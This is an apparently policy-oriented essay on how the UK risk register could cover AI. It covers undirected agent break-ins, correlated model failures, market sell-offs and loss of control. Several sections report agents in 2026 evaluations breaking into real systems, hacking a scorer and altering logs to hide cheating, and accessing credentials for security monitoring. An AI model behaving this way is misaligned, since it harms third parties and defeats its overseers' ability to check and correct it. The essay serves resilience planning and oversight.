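OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, its models had broken into real systems, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environment. Most of the time, the models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

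The agent that entered the Medicare portal was collecting health statistics and broke in after the portal blocked its access to some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It wasn't taking a hacking test, so sealing off such tests more carefully would not have prevented the break-in.

For the victims, these were much like ordinary break-ins. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside specialists and told the police. If the same agents had stolen data from a British data centre, the register's entry on cyber-attacks against data infrastructure would describe the damage well. The harm has been limited so far. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor".

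The cause of these attacks is much harder to fit into existing scenarios. Assessors estimate the likelihood of a cyber-attack partly by asking who wants to carry one out, and nobody wanted these. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR and Redwood found that the agents entered Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. One victim in Anthropic's case was attacked only because its web address matched the name of a fictional company in the exercise. Intelligence about hostile groups would not help assessors foresee an attack that starts this way.

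An assessor could instead treat these break-ins like industrial accidents and count how often they happen. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But four of the six hit the same organisation during the same exercise, and the rate reflects one configuration mistake. It could be far lower in a properly sealed environment, or higher for agents deliberately given internet access. Even a tiny rate could matter when developers do so many runs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of them, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

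It was also hard to tell who was responsible. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but thought the attacker was probably using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a model that anyone can download. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data, and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, Forlini reports. If the victim had been a British water company, officials might have spent that time suspecting a foreign government, since the NCSC links most of the infrastructure incidents it manages to states.

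Governments deter hostile states and criminals partly by threatening to punish them. This threat has no obvious effect on an AI agent, but it may deter the company that runs one. After the Medicare breach, Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether its laws suited such cases, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and the government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

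The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI is unlikely to be penalized for this breach. These plans resemble the rules for companies that handle dangerous chemicals more than the usual response to a hostile hacking group.

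The company running the agents could also stop these attacks at the source once it knew about them. Defenders can shut intruders out of their own network, but they can rarely stop a criminal gang abroad at the source. OpenAI deactivated the prototype that had led the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that its models might have reached the internet.

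A useful response plan would list whom to call at each AI developer and whom developers should call in government. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age.

When Hugging Face investigated, commercial AI models refused to analyse records of the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an open model on its own computers instead. Commercial models could also refuse to help after an attack by human criminals, so the response plan for every cyber entry should cover this problem.

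The register has no obvious place for these incidents. The UK Government divides risks into non-malicious ones, such as accidents and natural hazards, and threats from "malign actors who seek to do us harm". By that definition, a break-in that nobody intended is an accident, but the register classes all its cyber-attack entries as malicious. An entry such as digital resilience failure doesn't fit either, because it covers systems that stop working, and the Medicare portal was working when the agent broke in.

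The choice of category could change the likelihood score. If the chance of a serious break-in by an undirected agent were 2% a year, it would be about 4% over the two years used for malicious risks, which scores 3, and almost 10% over the five years used for accidents, which scores 4. Two years probably suits AI agents better because they are changing quickly, as malicious risks do, even though they fit the definition of accidents.

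A break-in by an AI agent that nobody directed is therefore only partly an amplified cyber-attack. The victims need the same help as in any other cyber-attack, but an assessor would have to rewrite the scenario's description of the cause, the warning signs and how to stop it.

### One model in many services

Many organisations may rely on the same AI model without realising it, because they buy different products built on it. If the model became unavailable, they would all lose it at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 entry on digital resilience failure already describes services shutting down together, including broadcasting and large numbers of smartphones. The entry's owner could allow for dependence on AI by raising its figures. The response would still be to restore the service and use backups in the meantime, so AI is an amplifier of this existing scenario.

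A model that keeps running but gives wrong answers is a different problem, because a failure that is large nationally could look trivial to each organisation. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 organisations each use the same model for 50 decisions a day, such as sorting medical referrals or checking benefit claims, and a faulty update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. A typical organisation would see three errors every two days instead of one, which staff could easily put down to chance. Nationally, the update would cause 2,000 extra errors a day, or 60,000 in a month.

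In this example there is no outage to announce, because nothing has shut down. The warning sign is a pattern that appears only when somebody pools reports from many organisations. Restoring the previous version of the model would stop the new errors, but staff would still have to find and correct the old ones, and some patients or claimants might already have been harmed. The digital resilience entry would need new warning signs and a new response to cover this.

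Ordinary software can also keep running for months while producing wrong results, so the gap isn't entirely due to AI. A general-purpose model makes the problem worse because it does many different jobs, so one fault could affect a hospital and a benefits office in ways that look unrelated. An entry on the silent failure of widely used software would probably cover both cases, and it could list AI as an amplifier.

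### AI systems in financial markets

Similar AI systems could also cause trouble by all acting the same way at once. Suppose 100 investment funds each have a 10% chance of selling heavily on a given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in ten million. If all 100 follow the same AI model, the average is still ten, but there is now a 10% chance that every fund sells at once. Prices would fall, and if the model responded to falling prices by selling, the first sales would trigger more. Real funds would be somewhere between deciding independently and all deciding the same way.

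One of the entries nearest to the sell-off in the 2023 register was an accidental technological failure affecting critical financial market infrastructure, which had a more than 25% chance of happening, according to The Record. Engineers can repair a failure of that kind, but they would have nothing to repair in the sell-off because every system would be working as its owner intended. The authorities might suspend trading or lend to firms that were short of cash. Anyone trying to predict the sell-off would need to know how similar the firms' models were.

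Investors could panic together long before AI, and the authorities would probably handle an AI-driven crash much as they would any other. A scenario for a sudden market crash could therefore treat AI as an amplifier, but that scenario still has to be written.

According to Cyprus Mail, the Bank of England warned in November 2026 about risks from frontier AI, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for more international cooperation to test new models. Such tests could reveal dangerous abilities in one model. They would help less with a sell-off like this, which depends on how many firms use similar models and could happen even if each model seemed sensible when tested alone.

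### Lasting loss of control

The known break-ins of 2026 ended once somebody understood what was happening. In a lasting loss of control, people could no longer correct an AI system or switch it off, perhaps because copies were running on untraceable computers or because essential services could no longer work without it. Changing the figures in an existing entry would not describe this event. It has no baseline, and a response plan that relied on the developer to shut down its system would fail.

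Evidence that this could happen is limited, and the 2026 incidents provide evidence both for and against it. Forlini reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face altered records of their own actions to hide their cheating from the test's scorer. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. In a separate test on the same day, another model used material that earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access. AI systems have therefore already interfered with records and gained access to tools that people need to supervise them.

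However, OpenAI says its models were trying to complete their tests, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Both companies could still stop their systems. Anthropic's newest model ended its attack unprompted once it recognised that the target was real, although an older one in the same position continued. The incidents show that developers can lose control of AI agents for days without noticing, but this falls far short of losing control permanently.

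An assessor who took the risk seriously would still struggle to score it. The top impact score has no upper limit, so a permanent loss of control could receive the same top score as a pandemic from which the country recovers. It would also fit neither the acute nor the chronic category well, because it could begin suddenly and never end.

The separate AI risk register that Jarvis mentioned to Parliament includes such scenarios, but the owners of the power and water entries need more than that listing to know what to prepare for.

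### The case for planning by consequence

Emergency planners can reasonably reply that a hospital without power needs generators, fuel and extra staff whether a storm, a foreign government or an AI agent cut it off. The UK already divides the work on this basis, so the health department doesn't need to know the cause of an outage before it starts responding. In its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK Government explains that in a national power outage, the energy department would concentrate on restoring supply while other departments dealt with the effects on their own sectors, such as health and education.

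Hugging Face contained the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it, which supports this argument. Causes are also hard to predict. A scenario written today about AI agents could be as wrong in its details as the flu scenario was before Covid-19, whereas spare generators would be useful even after an event nobody had imagined. Each new entry also takes officials' time.

Planners could add that prevention is mostly a job for AI developers and regulators, who are much better placed than a local resilience team to keep an agent inside its test environment.

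The reply is right about helping victims, and a hospital manager can safely ignore whether an attack came from an agent or a hacker. It is much weaker on prevention, because generators don't make an attack less likely, and which measures would do so depends on the cause. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of *alignment* (getting AI systems to act as their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios reports that some agents had received rewards in training after using methods the company never intended. Anthropic saw its own incidents as closer to an operational failure, and thought clearly telling the models which systems they could attack would probably have kept them off the internet.

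An official who recorded all of these as ordinary cyber-attacks would lead readers to focus on stronger passwords and faster patching. Those measures would help, since Anthropic's models got in partly through weak passwords, but they wouldn't address the source of the attacks. Risk owners also can't ignore prevention just because other people carry it out, because a likelihood score is partly an estimate of how well prevention is working.

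Early warning also depends on the cause. About a month before the first security alert, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents going online without permission. The alert came on 27 June, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face peaked two weeks later. All these signs were inside OpenAI, where a government watching hostile states and criminal gangs would not have seen them.

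Australian government systems failed to detect the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), and OpenAI did not report it until 12 weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was up to them, The Standard reports. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a breach of the UK's cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to Eastern Eye. With even two weeks' notice, a water company could disconnect its control systems from the internet, or a hospital could test its generators.

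Planning by consequence also assumes that the emergency will end. A hospital stores limited fuel because it expects engineers to restore the mains supply, and response teams can work long shifts because they expect to rest afterwards. If AI agents kept attacking the grid as fast as engineers repaired it, and nobody could switch them off, more fuel would only postpone the problem. The hospital would need to know which services it could run indefinitely without the grid. The government would need to have already decided who could order a developer to shut down an AI system, and to have used that power while a shutdown was still possible.

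## Should AI have entries of its own?

A single entry called "AI" would be of little use to emergency planners. The case is much stronger for an entry on serious incidents in which AI agents act without anyone directing them, because no existing entry describes how such an incident starts or how to stop it. For events already on the register, risk owners mainly need a shared estimate of how much AI adds to the risk. The UK has published neither the entry nor the estimate, though in October 2026 it announced work on how to respond to incidents involving agents.

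### The case for using existing entries

Each risk already has an owner. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) says this gives a clear line of accountability and lets those with "the most relevant expertise, relationships and levers" lead the response. An AI entry would probably go to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which knows about AI models but doesn't run water supplies or elections. If hackers used AI to cut off a town's water, water officials would still have to lead, and DSIT's entry would change little about what they did.

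The government also checks its preparations against the consequences of emergencies. In 2026 it tested 23 response capabilities against its worst-case planning assumptions, and its checks on local responders covered cyber-attacks and the loss of water, power and telecoms. On this view, a new entry is worth writing only if it describes an emergency those capabilities can't handle. Most AI-assisted attacks probably don't qualify, since the NCSC found that recent ones exploited old weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

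If AI had a separate entry, officials could also count the same attack twice. Suppose a water company has a 7% chance of a serious cyber-attack, and three percentage points of that are due to AI. If officials also put the three points in an AI entry, the two entries add up to 10%, although the real chance is still 7%. If they avoid this by taking the three points out of the water entry, its likelihood falls to 4% and its score from 4 to 3, so the water official prepares for a smaller risk than the company faces.

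The hardest objection to answer is that AI is a technology, not an event. Dan Jarvis, the minister who answered Parliament's question in February 2026, said officials keep the register under review so that it contains "the most appropriate scenarios" for emergency preparedness. Nobody could write one such scenario for AI as a whole, because it would have to cover everything from a biased recruitment tool to an engineered epidemic. A planner who read that "AI" scored 5 for both likelihood and impact would not know what to buy or whom to train.

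Uncertainty is a weaker reason to leave AI out. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of the upper house, says it is unclear how likely or harmful a loss of control over AI would be. But officials already score digital resilience failure, despite its very wide range of uncertainty. They had a real outage to start from when scoring that risk, and since the agent break-ins of 2026 they have real incidents to start from for AI, though none for a permanent loss of control.

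### What falls between departments

The Cabinet Office says AI brings "large, overlapping risks" to the economy, jobs and social trust. A system that gives each risk a separate owner handles overlaps badly. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a warning from Peter Wallich of the AI Security Institute that small gaps don't look like a problem until they stack up. He was talking about organisations that build AI into more and more of their work, but the same can happen on a risk register. A tool can triple the chance of ten different attacks without changing any of their scores, and no owner has a reason to look at the other nine risks.

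In 2023, Darren Jones asked the prime minister to set up a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track AI risk, Tech Monitor reported. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair, according to IBTimes UK. Burnham had needed persuading to give AI a minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Senior ministers are now responsible for the whole subject, but they still need somebody to estimate the total risk, because adding up scores from separate entries won't give them that estimate.

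A cause that many entries share can also have no owner. Suppose that testing new models for hacking ability before release cost £60 million a year and cut the expected harm from each of ten cyber entries by £10 million, or £100 million in total. The owner of any one risk would be spending £60 million to save £10 million, so none would pay for the testing. The water official can press companies to patch their controllers, but has no say over which models a developer releases.

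Some events may get no plan at all. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to respond to, and that dealing with one will require new expertise and capabilities. If so, such an incident meets the consequence planners' test for a new entry, because the government's existing capabilities would not be enough.

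### DSIT's separate list

In his answer of 25 February, Jarvis didn't say whether the national register would add loss-of-control scenarios. He pointed to the treatment of AI as a chronic risk and to DSIT's own AI risk register, which includes such scenarios and covers "the full spectrum" of AI risks to national security, defence, the economy and society.

The list existed at least two years before his answer. In February 2024 Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT, told Parliament that the Central AI Risk Function owned and managed it. This team assesses AI risks, monitors those on the list and finds an owner in government for each, while DSIT is responsible for measures that reduce several risks at once. By January 2025 the team was also working with the AI Security Institute to help departments reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government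 publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

In theory, this makes somebody responsible for shared causes and for finding AI risks that no department would think of as its own. In the example above, DSIT could pay for the £60 million of testing because it would see all ten benefits.

Most people who would have to act in an emergency can't see the list. When a member of Parliament asked in 2024 how many risks it contained, DSIT gave no number but said it would start publishing the register from spring 2024. No public version seems to have followed. A hospital manager or local emergency planner therefore knows that the government has thought about loss of control, but not what event it has in mind or how to respond.

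Some of the contents may be too sensitive to publish, but the rest of the list could still be public. The national register already groups its chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios to protect secret details. Other parts of government also publish specialist lists. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) from UKHSA, the agency that protects England against health threats, covers health emergencies over the next five years in more detail than the national register, which it is meant to complement. DSIT could publish a similar list for AI.

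Departments may not agree on what the list covers. Another question in February 2026 was how DSIT defines loss of control and whether other departments share the definition. Kanishka Narayan replied that many experts take the possibility seriously and described research into it, including a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He gave no definition and didn't say whether departments share one.

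In October the government briefly described the risk as autonomous AI systems that "evade human oversight". That would cover both an agent that leaves its test environment for an hour and is easily switched off, and one that nobody can ever switch off. The first has already happened, so its likelihood would be near the top of the scale, but nobody knows how likely the second is. Two departments that agreed about both cases could therefore score the same description at opposite ends of the matrix.

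It is also unclear what the government must do once a risk is on DSIT's list. A risk in the national assessment comes with planning, expert review and tests of the government's capabilities. DSIT's team finds owners for its risks, but the public answers don't specify whether those owners must write a response plan or whether anyone tests it. If no plan is required, the list only tracks AI risks, and the country could still be unprepared for them.

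### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 the government announced several measures on AI. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers will look at near-miss reporting and explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they couldn't adequately control its risks.

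These are mostly promises to examine options. According to ITPro, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. Her criticism is fair, but the work on responding to agents matters here because the government has started to plan for an event that has no scenario in its public register.

Planners normally begin with a scenario. For an agent incident, they need to know roughly how many agents there are, how many services the agents reach and how long it takes to find out who is running them. A reasonable worst case might involve ten times as many agents as the Hugging Face attack, inside several hospitals and utilities at once. If the NCSC and the AI Security Institute write down an assumption like that, they will have drafted much of an entry. Otherwise, each organisation will have to make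 up its own assumption.

The bill could provide some of the evidence for scoring an entry. It will require operators to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours and will extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, according to IT Pro. But an operator can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and Australia's government didn't notice the break-in at its Medicare portal. When an AI agent is involved, the developer's logs may be the only early evidence, so a reporting duty that applied only to victims would miss some of the most important cases.

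By late November, official warnings had become much stronger. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told the prime minister that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It did not score the likelihood, but its warning is hard to reconcile with the lack of a public scenario for such an event.

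The public register doesn't seem to have changed since July. The government's 2026 guide highlights six risks: a pandemic from an unknown disease, threats from states, water outages, power cuts, terrorism and major floods. AI could affect several of them, but none is an AI event. Officials update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they could add an AI event there before the next public edition.

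### Four designs

The government could include AI in the register in at least four ways. The owners in this table are the most likely candidates, not official proposals.

| Design | What it would count | Likely owner | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general AI entry | all serious harm in which AI plays a part | DSIT | counts attacks twice and gives planners no event to prepare for |
| New acute entries | AI-specific events, such as a mass break-in by agents nobody directed | DSIT, with the NCSC | thin evidence, and scenarios that date quickly |
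| Joint scenario | several existing events in a short period because of one AI tool or model | Cabinet Office | work by many departments at once |
| Standard AI allowance | the increase AI makes to each existing entry | DSIT or the AI Security Institute sets it; every risk owner applies it | frequent updates, and one error affects many scores |

These options would treat the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions differently. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) reports that Burnham confirmed the use of AI without saying whether it had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself. A general AI entry would count the attack either way. An entry for undirected agents would count it only if nobody had ordered the attack, since a criminal who sets an agent on a target is still a criminal attacker. A joint scenario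 would leave it out unless the same tool had also caused other emergencies. With an allowance, officials would treat it as an ordinary cyber-attack that AI had made more likely.

**A general AI entry** is the easiest to write and the least useful. It might draw attention to the subject, but the Cabinet committee and the AI minister already do that, and it would not help a water company work out how to prepare.

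**New acute entries** would take more work, but not much more if the government added only a few. A general entry on silent software failure would cover faulty AI models, leaving only agent incidents and a lasting loss of control to add. The register has 95 entries, so one or two more would create little work for anyone except their owners.

To add an entry on AI agents, officials would have to settle questions that no current risk owner has to answer, such as who can order a developer to shut down its system outside working hours and what happens if the developer is abroad. The details might be wrong within a year, but officials can rewrite or remove entries. In July 2026 they dropped the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies after the UK had reduced its reliance on them. A lasting loss of control is harder to include because any likelihood score would be close to a guess. The government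 could still publish a scenario without a score and ask each department which services it could run if the emergency didn't end.

**A joint scenario** would cover the combined effect of several attacks, which neither new entries nor better scores for old ones can do. It might describe attackers using the same AI tool against a water company, two hospital groups and a data centre in one month. Planners would use it to check whether there are enough water tankers and response teams for all of them. This wouldn't double-count any risk as long as planners didn't add the scenario's likelihood to those of the separate entries.

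The Cabinet Office is the obvious owner because it has strengthened its leadership role for emergencies that affect the whole system and is setting up independent panels to examine the plans for them. It could try out the scenario cheaply in an exercise. The government already plans to hold its largest home defence exercise in decades in 2027, to test responses to hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as hacking and sabotage.

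The nearest existing work is a set of five AI scenarios from the Government Office for Science. Aldane (2026), in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, describes them as a structured way to explore plausible AI futures and make policy more robust. They can help a minister judge whether a policy would still work under different kinds of progress in AI. An emergency planner needs a much narrower scenario that specifies a date, a place and the number of people without water.

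A standard AI allowance would work like the Environment Agency's climate allowances for floods. If the central allowance for cyber-attacks multiplied likelihoods by 1.5, an entry with a 4% chance before AI would rise to 6%, and its score would go from 3 to 4. Owners could use a different figure if they explained why. Those who had never considered AI could no longer leave last year's score in place, and outsiders could challenge a specific figure.

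The allowance could count AI twice, a problem the flood version mostly avoids. Engineers apply theirs to past river flows, but intelligence analysts estimate the chance of an attack from what hostile groups can do now, which already includes their use of AI. An owner who multiplied that estimate by 1.5 would be adding AI's current effect again. The owner would have to either apply the allowance to an estimate from before attackers used AI, which gets harder to make every year, or have it cover only the further increase expected during the next two years. The second option seems more practical.

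When owners guess separately, some will guess too high and others too low. If they shared an official allowance that was twice what it should be, every cyber score that relied on it would be wrong in the same direction. The quality of the evidence also varies across the three fields. There is some basis for an allowance for cyber-attacks. For biology there are at least forecasts, though forecasters disagree enormously about the baseline. For election interference, officials haven't published a baseline to multiply.

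These designs can be combined, except for the general entry, which would overlap with all the others. The government could reasonably start with an agent entry and a provisional cyber allowance, since work on the agent response has begun and the cyber evidence is the most developed. It is also reviewing the method behind its classified assessment, partly to consider multiple scenarios for risks, and will make changes from 2027. "Multiple scenarios" may only mean several versions of one event, such as a long outage at one water company and short outages at twenty. Officials would have to extend the idea to cover different events with one cause, which would be easier now than after every department has learned the new method.
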